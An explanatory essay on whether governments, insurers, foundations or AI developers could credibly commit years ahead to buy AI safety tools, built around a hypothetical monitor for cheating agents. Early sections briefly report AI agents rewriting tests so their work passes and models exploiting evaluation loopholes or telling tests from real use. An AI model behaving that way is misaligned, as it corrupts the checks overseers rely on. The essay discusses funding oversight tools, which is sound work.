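# Which institutions could credibly commit to buy AI safety tools years ahead

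## What would it mean to buy an AI safety tool years ahead?

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet, if someone makes it and it passes stated tests. Governments and foundations have made such promises for vaccines, and the payments company Stripe leads one for removing carbon dioxide from the air. The promise gives firms a reason to spend money on research that no existing market would repay. In the last few years, a handful of people have suggested doing the same for products that make artificial intelligence safer. Whether that could work depends a good deal on who makes the promise, because the product may take years to build and the buyer must still be able to pay when it is ready.

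### The tools, and who pays for them now

An AI safety tool is a product that helps people find, measure or prevent dangerous behaviour in AI systems. One example is an evaluation suite, a set of tests that show what a model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it will help a user attack a computer network. A monitor checks an AI system's activity as it runs and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Interpretability tools help people find out why a model behaves as it does by examining the numbers it uses to compute its answers. A tool maker is a firm or research group that builds and sells any of these tools. It is usually separate from the frontier developers, the companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that build the most capable AI models.

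Suppose a small firm believes that in four years it could build a monitor that flags when an AI agent is cheating on its task. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, such as repairing a faulty program. An agent told to make a program pass its tests will sometimes rewrite the tests instead of fixing the fault. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by over 100 experts, found that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often, and more often tell a test from real use. Cruder monitors exist, but this one would have to work on the agents of 2030, from several developers, including agents that hide what they are doing. The firm has good engineers but no reputation and no sales.

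The firm could apply for a grant. More grants are available than there used to be, though the sums are small compared with the industry's spending. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) put philanthropic funding for AI safety and security research at around $200 million a year, roughly $1 for every $400 spent on making AI more capable. There is now public money too. The Alignment Project, an international fund that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in 2025, gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, with grants capped at £1 million each. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, manages a research fund of a little over $10 million. A grant from any of these might pay for a prototype, but the firm still wouldn't know whether anyone would buy the finished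 monitor.

Frontier developers also pay for safety work by employing their own safety staff. These teams build what their employer needs for its own models, and have no particular reason to make a product that a rival could install.

A small market of outside evaluators also exists. Anthropic offered in 2024 to pay third parties to develop evaluations and described the field as limited, The Stack reported in *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools*. Demand has grown since, but steady payment has not followed. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, says independent assessors still lack a suitable funding mechanism and rely on unpredictable philanthropy. Governments are customers of a sort, because the American, British and European bodies that test frontier models are small teams that have to subcontract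 or rely on outside experts to do their basic job, according to Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors.

The thin market is easy to explain. An August 2026 post from the Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, lists four reasons why firms under-supply useful inventions, and at least two of them fit the monitor closely. First, much of the benefit would go to people who never buy the monitor but whom a cheating agent might harm. Second, the likely customers are a few very large companies, which can bargain the price down until it no longer covers the cost of invention. Prices can end up far below an invention's value to society. CGD cites an estimate that the capacity to make three billion courses of COVID-19 vaccine a year was worth $5,800 per course to the world, while buyers paid between $6 and $40. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI monitors.

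### Push, pull and the promise to buy

Economists divide research funding into push and pull. Push funding, such as grants and salaries, pays for effort in advance, whether or not anything comes of it. Pull funding pays only for results. The simplest example is a prize, a lump sum for whoever reaches the target.

An advance purchase commitment is pull funding in the form of an order, which the buyer may place with one named supplier. An advance market commitment (AMC) is the version open to any supplier who meets the conditions, with the price or subsidy set beforehand. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical AMC as a fund that tops up the price of a product nobody has invented yet. The best-known example, a $1.5 billion commitment for pneumococcal vaccines, worked this way.

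For the cheating monitor, a sponsor might promise to add $200,000 to whatever a customer pays for each of the first 150 yearly licences, which caps its bill at $30 million (all figures here are invented). To qualify, a monitor must catch at least 90% of the cheating in a secret collection of agent recordings and raise false alarms on no more than 1% of honest runs. An adjudicator, who can be an independent person or panel, runs the test and decides whether a monitor qualifies. More than one firm can pass and draw on the fund, and the sponsor pays nothing if none passes.

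The firm earns the top-up only when somebody installs the tool, whereas a prize would reward the first working monitor whether or not anyone used it. The Market Shaping Accelerator's *Market Shaping Resources* counts this among the attractions of pull funding, because firms have to make something that customers want as well as something that works in the laboratory. A unit is harder to define for software than for vaccines. Vaccines are counted in doses, but a unit of monitoring could be a licence, a model or an hour of agent activity, and a poor choice would encourage a firm to sell many units that each provide very little monitoring.

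For the small firm, the main advantage of such a promise over a grant is that nobody has to recognise the firm's merits in advance. Grant-makers have to judge those merits, which is hard. The Paris Peace Forum cites research on grant review in which two reviewers of the same proposal, beyond a summary verdict, agreed about as often as chance would predict. An unknown firm with an odd approach does badly under grant review, particularly if it knows few people in the field. Under an AMC, the firm judges its own chances, using knowledge of its costs and abilities that no outsider has, and can enter without anyone's approval if the odds look good.

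In an economic model by Sayed and Snyder, pull funding selects firms on both their costs and their likelihood of success. This helps the sponsor because the firms that come forward are more likely to deliver, but the sponsor also pays capable, low-cost firms more than they would have needed to do the work.

In the mid-2000s, NASA withdrew a contract it had given to one company, Kistler Aerospace, to carry supplies to the International Space Station. It then held an open competition with fixed payments for each development milestone. Clancy and colleagues credit the change with letting in new entrants such as SpaceX. Milestone payments are easier for a young company to manage than an AMC that pays at the end.

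The main drawback for the small firm is that it must find four years of wages before it receives any of the money. Clancy and colleagues point out that this burden grows with the wait, so only firms with patient investors can take part in long projects. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, an entry for an essay contest on how to spend the OpenAI Foundation's funds, argues that a big enough reward will attract investors, who will back promising entrants in return for shares. That may be right, but the investors will then want to know what the promise is worth, since the buyer can change its priorities (time inconsistency) or force the price down once the firm has spent its money (hold-up).

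Another limit of guaranteed demand is that it cannot replace missing scientific advances, as an American motor fuel law shows. From 2007, Congress required fuel suppliers to blend in rising volumes of biofuel. Corn ethanol met its targets through 2022, but ethanol from the fibrous parts of plants fell far short, and regulators had to cut the required volumes repeatedly. According to Clancy and colleagues, this was because corn ethanol needed only wider deployment, while the other kind still needed scientific advances. The cheating monitor is probably somewhere between the two, since people know how to build monitors but not how to build one that a much more capable agent cannot fool.

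### How far the idea has come for AI safety

As of early December 2026, no government, insurer, foundation or AI company has publicly signed an advance market commitment (AMC) for an AI safety tool, and no public proposal seems to name a buyer, a price and a qualifying test.

So far, there are only scattered suggestions. In a comment on Pinsent's June 2024 forum post, *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, one reader mentioned a group that was thinking about an AMC for "AI Safety" credits and invited collaborators, but did not explain what a credit would be. In a 2025 memo, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) recommended that the US government use AMCs where clear technical milestones are possible, and gave the example of a secure computing environment for training large models. FAS also argued that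 companies can fail to coordinate on such work "without a clear demand signal", which an AMC supplies.

Bengio and colleagues list advance market commitments (AMCs) among the incentives governments might use to encourage resilience, alongside tax credits, public procurement policies and lighter regulation. This is the most prominent mention of the idea, but it is thin. They use "resilience" to mean society's whole capacity to withstand AI-related harm, from vaccine stockpiles to media literacy, and their survey makes no specific policy recommendations. The only work cited there with AMCs in its title is about the pneumococcal vaccine.

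Delaney (2026) suggests a more concrete option in *AI safety prizes*, an AMC for a set number of devices that would restrict a data centre to running existing AI models, not training new ones. Delaney picks hardware because engineers can say in detail what it has to do, and is pessimistic about specifying a solution to AI alignment as exactly. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably act as people intend.

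Clancy and colleagues use AI safety as their example of the same difficulty. They write that a policymaker may be sure that AI systems are dangerous but have no way to describe a provably safe one or to check whether anybody has built it. In their scheme, that rules out an AMC. A funder who can describe the problem but neither the solution nor the best team can only build up the field, offer tax credits, or award a prize to whichever entrant does best.

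The objection is right about "a safe AI system" but has much less force against a tool with one measurable job. Delaney places the oversight of untrusted AI systems midway between hardware and alignment, and sketches a contest in which entrants use a weak model to catch the malicious actions of a stronger one, with a minimum reliability and a limit on computing power. The cheating monitor closely resembles this. Its weak point is that a buyer writing terms in 2026 has to describe a good monitor for agents nobody has seen, and someone both sides trust would have to refresh the secret recordings with each generation of models.

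A reader of *Pulling on AI safety with money* suggested that if a safety problem has a precise measure of success, an AI system may already be able to work on it without a prize. The reply was that AI systems do research best when they can measure small improvements, and worst when the goal is explicit but the method is unknown, and that prizes are meant for the second kind of problem. That distinction may not last long. Even then, if AI labour made the monitor cheap to build, the sponsor would have overpaid but would still have the monitor.

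The silence is also partly due to how rare AMCs are in every field. CGD counts only a handful in the 17 years since the pneumococcal commitment began, and blames high costs, slow design and a shortage of institutions able to run them. The Market Shaping Accelerator has designed $10 billion to $12 billion of pull funding, with projects ranging from water sensors at $12 million to broad-spectrum antivirals at $3.5 billion, but none of it is for AI safety.

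### Who might make the promise

Five kinds of institution have some reason to buy such a monitor in advance.

- Government AI safety institutes, such as UK AISI, test frontier models for their governments and could probably judge a monitor better than most buyers.
- Public procurement agencies buy for whole departments and sign long contracts as a matter of routine, and Britain's government has already made an advance commitment to buy AI chips.
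- Insurers that cover losses from AI would save money if a tool prevented some of the claims.
- Philanthropic funders have no elections to face and can pay for things from which they gain nothing.
- A consortium of frontier developers would bring together the companies most likely to use the monitor.

The head of the small firm would want to answer the same four questions about each potential buyer. How many years ahead can the buyer set money aside, in law and in practice? If it refused to pay, would a court force it to? How strongly will it be tempted to back out once the monitor exists? Given those answers, would a sensible tool maker spend four years' wages relying on the buyer's promise?

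## What makes a promise to buy believable?

Suppose the small firm spends $20 million on its monitor, finishes it at the end of 2030 and passes the buyer's test. The buyer promised in 2026 to pay $120 million. It made that promise to get the research started, and now the research is over. The firm cannot recover its $20 million by refusing to sell, and each copy of the software costs almost nothing to make. So the buyer offers $5 million, enough to cover copies and customer support with a little left over. The firm will probably accept, because otherwise it would get nothing.

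The head of the firm can foresee this in 2026. If nothing holds the buyer to its promise, the firm's sensible choice is to build something else, and in 2030 the buyer has no monitor to buy. Both would have been better off if the buyer had been unable to break its promise.

This story involves two problems, time inconsistency and hold-up. The buyer is time inconsistent because keeping the promise looked like its best policy in 2026 but no longer does in 2030. Hold-up occurs when it makes a low offer to a seller that has already spent its money. The two often occur together, but either can happen alone. A new minister who drops the programme because priorities have changed is time inconsistent but isn't trying to force down the price, and a big customer can hold up a supplier it never promised anything.

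The Center for Global Development's *Making Markets for Vaccines* (2005), a plan for commitments to buy vaccines by a working group of economists, lawyers and health experts, explains that a later change of policy does harm in advance, because people predict it and adjust their behaviour today. Vaccine makers were used to making such predictions. The governments that buy vaccines for poor countries also regulate them and rule on patents, which gives them several ways to push the price down towards the cost of production. One senior executive told the group that discovering an AIDS vaccine would be the company's "worst nightmare", because it would have to give the vaccine away.

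*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or costly. A commitment is credible when other people believe the actor will keep it. A buyer's promise needs to be both binding and credible, because a firm that doubts even a perfectly binding contract will stay out of the market.

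### Bargaining after the money is spent

*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) turns this story into a model in which a donor buys vaccine for a poor country from a single firm. The firm pays for its research and factory before the two sides bargain over the price and split the gains from trade. The firm's share is β, a number between 0 and 1 that represents its bargaining power. The money it has already spent doesn't affect the bargain, because the firm can't recover it whether or not they agree. The firm therefore pays the whole cost of the investment but collects only a fraction β of the resulting gains from trade.

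A firm that has to bargain with a donor after building a factory will build less capacity than the donor would if it owned the factory. If a dose costs c to make and the capacity to make it costs κ, the donor would add capacity until one more dose was worth only c + κ to it. The firm keeps only a share β of the gains, so it stops when one more dose is worth c + κ/β to the donor. If β is a quarter, the firm builds as though capacity cost four times what it does. As β falls towards zero, the firm builds nothing, and the problem disappears only when β reaches 1 and the firm keeps all the gains.

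Software needs almost no factory, so a tool maker risks its research budget. Suppose a finished monitor would be worth $100 million to the buyer, the research costs $20 million, and β, the firm's share of the value in bargaining, is 0.15. Ignoring for now the risk of failure and the wait, the firm expects to negotiate a price of $15 million. That wouldn't cover the research, so it doesn't start, and the two sides together lose the $80 million by which the monitor's value exceeds its cost.

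A fund can fix this if the donor puts money in escrow, where a third party holds it for this purchase alone. Both sides then gain by agreeing to trade and releasing the money. But in the basic version of the model either side can still refuse to trade, so the firm captures only β of the fund as well. To close the firm's $5 million shortfall, the donor must lock up about $33 million, most of which it then wins back by bargaining for a lower price. If unspent money can return to the donor, the fund does not change the outcome of the bargain, because every dollar that goes to the firm is a dollar the donor could have kept.

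Locking the money in a fund also gives the donor and the firm a reason to collude. Nobody can write specifications years ahead that exclude every useless product, so both would gain by approving a useless one and dividing the money. Kremer and colleagues would have the country that uses the vaccine pay a small part of the price, since it has no reason to spend anything on a worthless product. For the cheating monitor, each customer would similarly pay part of the licence fee.

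### Would a court make the buyer pay?

Kremer, one of the three, had been much less worried about locking money away two decades earlier. In *Creating Markets for New Vaccines* (2001), he argued that existing law already provides most of the credibility a sponsor needs. Courts treat a publicly advertised contest as a contract, so a sponsor who changes the rules after somebody has done what the contest required is generally in breach. Advertisements to buy a specified good at a specified price can also bind the advertiser. If the rules name an independent judge, courts almost always accept the judge's decision, unless the judge acted in bad faith or exceeded the powers the rules gave.

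Kremer concluded that a sponsor with enough money does not need to set it aside in a separate account. A buyer that wants to escape an enforceable contract will usually claim that the product does not qualify or needs another round of tests, rather than refuse outright. So credibility depends mainly on the rules for eligibility and price, and on who interprets them.

The British government once offered £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea, and John Harrison eventually won it with a chronometer. On one account, the prize committee favoured an astronomical method and kept demanding improvements and new trials until the king stepped in. The economic historian Paul David thinks the committee's conditions were reasonable. If historians still disagree about whether that committee was fair, a maker of AI safety tools could find it hard to judge a similar one in advance.

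For the monitor, whoever chooses the secret recordings of agents holds much of this power. An adjudicator who wanted to save the buyer money could choose recordings of cheating so subtle that no monitor would catch 90% of it. Kremer recommended appointing adjudicators for long terms, as governments do with central bankers, and including people who have worked in the industry. He also wanted a minimum price fixed in advance and rules clear enough to leave adjudicators little discretion.

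The 2005 Center for Global Development working group, which Kremer co-chaired, wrote these ideas into a draft contract. Its adjudicators could relax the technical requirements, but could tighten them only after a major change in the disease or its treatment, and only by a three-quarters vote that a court could review. Once they approved a vaccine, the sponsor had 30 days to sign the purchase agreement if the supplier requested it. The group also rejected escrow, arguing that it would raise costs and tie up money that sponsors could use sooner. It preferred a two-sided contract that would bind the sponsors once firms had signed, because a sponsor might withdraw an open offer before anyone had accepted it.

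This works for a solvent buyer that a supplier can sue for the full price, but some possible buyers of AI safety tools are not like that. Kremer noted that promises by national governments and international bodies might raise further legal issues, and left them for later research. Governments often keep a right of termination for convenience, which lets them cancel a contract and pay the supplier's costs but usually not its lost profit. The 2005 draft required governments to waive their immunity from lawsuits, but left the section on remedies for breach blank.

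The buyer must be solvent when the payment falls due, which may be years after signing. A consortium might sign the contract through a company that has no assets of its own. If the buyer refuses to pay, the tool maker also has to survive the lawsuit. A firm that has spent everything on research can hardly fight for two years against what may be its only large customer, and would probably settle for less. A court also wouldn't help if an honest adjudicator made a mistake.

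Kremer's two positions are closer than they look. In the 2020 model, the basic commitment gives the firm no way to force a sale, while in 2001 Kremer assumed that the firm could sue for the price. Kremer and colleagues note that letting the firm sue over diverted money would restore the value of the fund. Locked money therefore matters most where a court would be slow or award much less than the promised price.

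### How sure does the tool maker need to be?

A tool maker can gather these worries into one number, the honour probability h. This is the chance, as the tool maker sees it, that the buyer will pay in full for a qualifying tool. A tool maker that cares only about average returns should invest if

h × s × V / (1 + r)^T ≥ I

Here, I is the cost of the research, and s is the chance that it produces a qualifying tool. V is the payment minus the cost of supplying the tool. T is the number of years until the payment arrives, and r is the yearly return that investors demand. Dividing by (1 + r)^T converts a future payment to its value today.

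Suppose the monitor takes $20 million to develop (I) and has a 40% chance of working (s), and the buyer promises $120 million (V) in four years (T). All figures in this example are illustrative. At a discount rate of 15% a year (r), a dollar paid in four years is worth about 57 cents today, so a completely reliable promise would be worth $27.4 million today after allowing for the chance of failure. To break even on its $20 million, the firm must think the buyer is about 73% likely to pay (h). If it thinks the buyer is only 50% likely to pay, V has to rise to about $175 million.

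Modest doubts about a buyer can push h below 0.73. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that the money will be gone by 2030, a 10% chance that the adjudicator will be unfair, and a 10% chance that the buyer will refuse to pay and get away with it. If these risks are independent, h is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, and the project only just breaks even. Small changes to the project also change the break-even value of h a lot.

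| Change to the example | Break-even h |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| The tool is ready, and the buyer pays, after two years | 0.55 |
| The buyer pays two years late, after six years | 0.96 |
| The buyer pays three years late, after seven years | Above 1, so no promise is enough |
| The chance of technical success is 0.3 | 0.97 |

The $30 million top-up fund imagined earlier for the monitor looks small by this measure. Even if everybody fully trusted the sponsor, the fund would justify at most $7 million of research, using the original figures for risk and delay and excluding what customers pay themselves.

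The rule can be too harsh because it treats a broken promise as worth nothing. In Kremer's example, a sponsor has a 90% chance of paying in full and a 10% chance of forcing the price down to half, so firms act as though the promise were worth 95% of its face value. If a defaulting buyer paid half for the monitor, the firm could invest with h as low as 0.46. But software costs little to copy, so a buyer could offer far less than half.

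Kremer also pointed out that doubt about whether the sponsor will pay is less wasteful than it seems, because it lowers the sponsor's expected cost in the same proportion as the supplier's expected revenue. In the monitor example, a promise of $87 million that is certain to be kept is worth the same to the firm as a promise of $175 million with a 50% chance of being kept, and each costs the buyer $35 million on average once the chance of technical failure is included. On this view, the loss comes from risk aversion, since both sides would prefer a sure $950 million to a gamble between $1 billion and $500 million with the same average.

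That argument assumes the firm judges the buyer correctly. If the buyer is certain to pay but the firm puts the chance at 50%, the buyer must still offer $175 million, and its poor reputation doubles its expected bill to $70 million. Offering more can also backfire, because a larger promise is more tempting to break. Risk aversion matters too for a firm with only one product, because it can't offset a broken promise with promises that other buyers kept.

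### What suppliers said when asked

The 2005 working group put the idea to several former executives and 14 named firms: eight biotechnology companies, five multinational vaccine manufacturers and the Serum Institute of India. Citing real cases, the firms said they did not trust the public sector to keep funding promises that were not legally binding. They said a private foundation among the sponsors would make a commitment enormously more credible. They also worried that adjudicators might abuse their position, and there was strong support for appointing people with recent industry experience.

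Their complaints about ordinary vaccine purchasing were similar. Most firms that sold through public buyers disliked the short purchase agreements, unenforceable contracts and unreliable demand forecasts. They told the Center for Global Development group that a successful purchase would persuade them more than anything else, and they wanted sponsors to start with products that were nearly ready. Some were unwilling to work on a malaria vaccine at all, given the state of the science, which in the investment rule means their s was too low for any h to justify investing.

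Fourteen firms are a small sample, and the group reported themes without saying how many firms held each view. The group was also designing the commitment it asked about, and the firms had an obvious interest in asking for firmer guarantees. Vaccine companies also had years of experience with public buyers, which a young AI company will lack. The consultation is still useful evidence about what suppliers look for. Their distrust of non-binding promises seems likely to apply to AI tool makers as well, because it comes from having to spend first and be paid later. Their preference for foundations is less certain to apply, as it may reflect the particular governments and foundations these firms knew.

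### Why AI makes backing out more tempting

A malaria vaccine that works one year will usually work the next. Kremer expected a programme to watch for resistance after buying began and to reconsider its purchases if resistance spread. Frontier AI developers, however, will replace their models several times in the four years it takes to build the monitor, so by 2030 the buyer may sincerely prefer a different tool to the one it ordered.

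The 2005 draft let sponsors leave if circumstances changed enough, for example if other methods cut the burden of the disease by more than half or three-quarters. That would be rare for a vaccine. But an equally broad clause in an AI contract, such as one that applied if the technology had changed substantially, would let the buyer leave almost every time. A better contract would specify which agents the monitor must handle, who updates the recordings and until what date, and what the buyer pays for later updates. The buyer should not pay for a monitor that fails the agreed test, and s already covers that risk, but the firm cannot price the risk that the buyer will change the test.

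An institution can promise money for safety before knowing which technology will work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled an AI laboratory that divides its computing power between making its models more capable, making them safe and serving customers. Among the simple fixed-share rules tested, committing before the safety technology was known had little downside, unless the safety work also advanced capability. But that laboratory commits only a share of its computing power, which it can later use for whatever safety research looks best. The buyer of a monitor commits to a specification, though it can keep some of that flexibility by specifying results rather than methods. The Center for Global Development group recommended this approach for a malaria vaccine. The contract would set a minimum length of protection without saying which stage of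 the parasite's life the vaccine should attack.

The other new temptation is to copy the tool cheaply instead of buying it. A company that wants to copy a vaccine needs a factory, clinical trials and a regulator's approval, and may have to wait for a patent to expire. Copyright protects the monitor's code but not the idea behind it. In 2030, a buyer that understood how the monitor worked might use AI coding agents to build its own version for $1 million. Officials would then have to explain why they were paying $120 million for the original. Kremer and colleagues warned that critics can attack even a well-designed commitment as a giveaway when the supplier's costs turn out to be low, and here everyone could see how little a copy cost.

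Falling research costs could also delay the work. Kremer showed that suppliers may wait if the price on offer rises much faster than the interest rate, and rapidly falling research costs give them a similar reason to wait. But AI could also help the tool maker finish sooner, which would lower the break-even h and leave the buyer less time to change its mind. A buyer can get the same benefits by ordering tools that are two years away before those that are six years away.

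### Four tests for a buyer

The first test is the budget horizon, the number of years from signing to the last date on which the institution can pay without asking anyone for new money. For a government body, new money usually means a new appropriation, which is a legislature's permission to spend a given sum for a given purpose and period. For a foundation or consortium, it means another vote by the board or members. The legal limit and normal practice need separate counts, since a body that may lawfully sign for ten years may never have signed for more than two. For the monitor, the horizon has to cover four years of development and the years of purchases that follow.

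Enforceability is the share of V that the tool maker could expect to recover in court, after legal costs and delay, if the adjudicator approved the tool and the buyer refused to pay. It depends on whether the contract binds the buyer, whether the buyer has assets, and whether a court would award the price or only the maker's costs. If the court awarded only costs, the monitor's maker would get $20 million of the promised $120 million. Only four in ten such projects succeed, so a firm that just gets its costs back when it succeeds will lose money on average.

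Temptation is what the buyer would gain by refusing to pay on the day the tool qualifies, minus what it would lose. The gain is V minus the price at which the buyer could then get the same tool or a substitute, which for the monitor might be $115 million. The losses include damages, embarrassment for the people who made the decision, and the trust of suppliers the buyer will need again. Kremer thought the US Defense Department had an advantage on this last point because contractors expect it to keep buying weapons indefinitely. A fair estimate of temptation covers both a normal year and a bad one, such as the year after an election or a crash in AI shares.

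The last test is supplier belief, the value of h that a tool maker and its investors would estimate in 2026. They can read the contract, check whether the money exists, find out who the adjudicators are and ask earlier suppliers whether the buyer paid them. Their estimate may be wrong, but they will use it to decide whether to start the research. A buyer passes if their estimate of h is at least the break-even figure for the tool it wants, which is 0.73 for the monitor and higher for anything slower or less certain to work.

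## Could a government AI safety institute make the promise?

UK AISI is one of the few public bodies whose own staff could tell a good monitor from a bad one. But it has planned to spend about £60 million a year on everything it does, and the promise for the cheating monitor is $120 million, or about £90 million. Its American counterpart has a far smaller budget. The size of the promise is therefore a problem for both institutes, regardless of whether they would keep it.

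### What the institutes can spend, and until when

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so it is part of a ministry rather than a separate body. In June 2025 the Treasury set the ministry's budget for several years, and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* put the institute's share at £240 million. DSIT (2025) later published the yearly figures: £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million in each of the next four years, to maintain current operations.

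The British financial year ends in March, so these figures run out in March 2030, nine months before the monitor is finished. DSIT also tells readers to treat the figures as a guide, and it can move money out of programmes that underspend or underperform. It still has to ask Parliament for its money each year, in a request called the Main Estimate.

The freedom to move unspent money is a problem for an advance purchase commitment. A fund reserved for a monitor still in development would spend nothing from 2027 to 2029, even if the research were going perfectly. It would look much like a programme nobody wanted to an official looking for savings. DSIT can carry some money from one year to the next, but the example it gives is a project with unavoidable delays.

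The ministry's plans for the Met Office, Britain's weather service, are more encouraging. DSIT has provisionally budgeted £327 million for it in 2026/27, £456 million in 2027/28 and £337 million in 2028/29. The middle year is roughly £120 million higher because a contract commits the Met Office to pay for a supercomputer milestone. So the ministry can plan a one-off payment larger than the price of the monitor two years ahead, when a contract requires it. However, a supercomputer milestone has an expected date, whereas nobody could say in 2026 which year the bill for the monitor would arrive, if at all.

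In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, nominally enough to buy the whole monitor. The Treasury did not specify which years the money would cover, and it described the purpose as testing, research and technical standards. This doesn't rule out buying tools, but the institute's directors would have to choose a monitor over the staff and computing power they already want.

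The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. For fiscal 2026, Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's work on AI, including up to $10 million for CAISI but no guaranteed minimum, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. NIST (2026) has asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. Even at $28 million a year, the monitor would cost more than CAISI's entire budget for four years.

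Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, and Congress has still not settled the budget for it. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release five of its funding bills until 12 November. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* explains that a temporary law provides funding until 11 December. It is hard to see how CAISI could promise a payment in 2030 when it doesn't know its budget for the current year.

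Other countries' institutes don't look like better payers. Canada's began in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, which would run out before the monitor was ready. Part of its research programme runs through CIFAR, a Canadian research charity. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four new alignment projects that will each receive $165,000 for one year, and possibly funding for a second. Japan's institute is in a government-affiliated information technology agency, Singapore's is in a university, and the EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. Each of these would also need its host to sign a big contract.

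### Who would owe the money?

A contract with UK AISI would be a contract with its ministry, DSIT. Researchers who wanted a grant from the Alignment Project had to apply through DSIT's funding portal, according to AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. CAISI is a centre inside NIST, so it also has to rely on its parent department, Commerce, for the power to sign contracts.

A ministry is a safer debtor for the tool maker than a small independent institute, because it is much less likely to run out of money and would still owe the debt if it renamed or closed its safety institute. But getting the contract signed would be harder, because the people who understand why the monitor matters can't commit the money by themselves, and the people who can have many other uses for £90 million. Even a signed contract would probably include the government's usual right to cancel.

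An unsigned plan has none of this protection. It depends on the same people, or successors who agree with them, still being in charge when the tool is ready.

### New names, new purposes and new directors

Britain's institute began in 2023 as a taskforce under a Conservative government. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025, under Labour, with more emphasis on crime and national security. In September 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, stepped back to become vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributed the move to personal circumstances. The institute still has a fairly good record for a public body only three years old. Its main work, testing advanced models, has survived a change of governing party and a new prime minister, and its planned funding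 has grown.

The American record is worse. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 the Trump administration turned it into CAISI. The Commerce Department's announcement, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". In its request for more money in fiscal 2027, NIST writes of speeding up innovation and of American dominance over foreign competitors.

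In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run CAISI. It then gave the job to Chris Fall while Burns was still in the hiring process, according to unnamed sources in Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned three months after taking over. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head in July, and ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) still listed him as leading both organisations in September.

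Suppose the US AI Safety Institute had announced in 2024 that in 2028 it would buy a monitor to detect cheating by AI agents. By 2026, a tool maker halfway through the work would be relying on a centre with a different name and purpose, whose head also had another full-time job. That person might still want the monitor, because companies won't hand much work to agents that cheat, so it could also help American industry. But the tool maker would have had to guess in 2024 that this argument would persuade an administration that hadn't yet taken office.

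Anyone relying on a promise made in 2026 has to make similar guesses. The United States will elect a president in November 2028 and Britain must hold a general election by August 2029, both before the monitor is finished.

### The second round of the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the closest thing to a test of whether a safety institute sticks to its announced plans. UK AISI announced plans for another round and then changed them within months. The project pays grants, so it is push funding, and nobody has accused UK AISI of breaking a contract.

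UK AISI launched the Alignment Project fund on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million (AI Security Institute, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). First applications were due by 10 September. By the time the government announced the first grants on 20 February 2026, the total had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI and further support from Microsoft and others. The partners also included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian and Australian governments and several philanthropic funders. The money went to 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000 each.

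That February announcement, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, also said a second round was due to open. GovConExec's *OpenAI, Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project to Strengthen Safe AI Development* gave the expected date as that summer. On the project's own website, the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* also said applications were "expected to reopen in summer 2026".

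The institute later changed its mind. The fund's home page, AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, now says that applications are closed and that the institute is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to run further academic grant programmes. The notice is undated and gives no reason.

Several explanations are plausible. The institute's planned budget fell by £6 million in April 2026, and the extra £120 million came only in October, too late for a summer round. Its alignment researchers had also offered to advise the projects they funded, and sixty projects may have been as many as they could handle. Or the institute may have decided that a different kind of grant would work better. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right, which makes it harder for a supplier to estimate whether the same thing will happen again.

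The change probably did most researchers little harm, since anyone who had drafted a proposal for the summer could send it to another funder. But a tool maker that had spent $20 million because of a similar announcement would have no other buyer.

This case is good evidence that UK AISI can be tempted to back out of a plan. It could drop an announced plan without paying damages or even explaining itself, so it faced almost none of the loss that is supposed to hold a buyer to its word. One case doesn't prove that the institute breaks its promises, though. The first round ended up much larger than the launch announcement had suggested, and "expected" is a cautious word.

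A firm that sees a 10% chance of an unfair adjudicator must think the money is at least 81% likely to still be available at the end of 2030 to reach the four-year monitor's break-even figure of 0.73. A signed contract with DSIT might meet that standard, depending on its cancellation terms. An announcement by either institute almost certainly wouldn't if it promised money for a date beyond the institute's published budget and the next election.

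### Why an institute would make a good judge

The institutes look much stronger as adjudicators than as buyers. UK AISI has over 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and priority access to leading models. The monitor's adjudicator needs that expertise and access to keep the secret recordings up to date and to recognise when a monitor has only learned the quirks of last year's agents.

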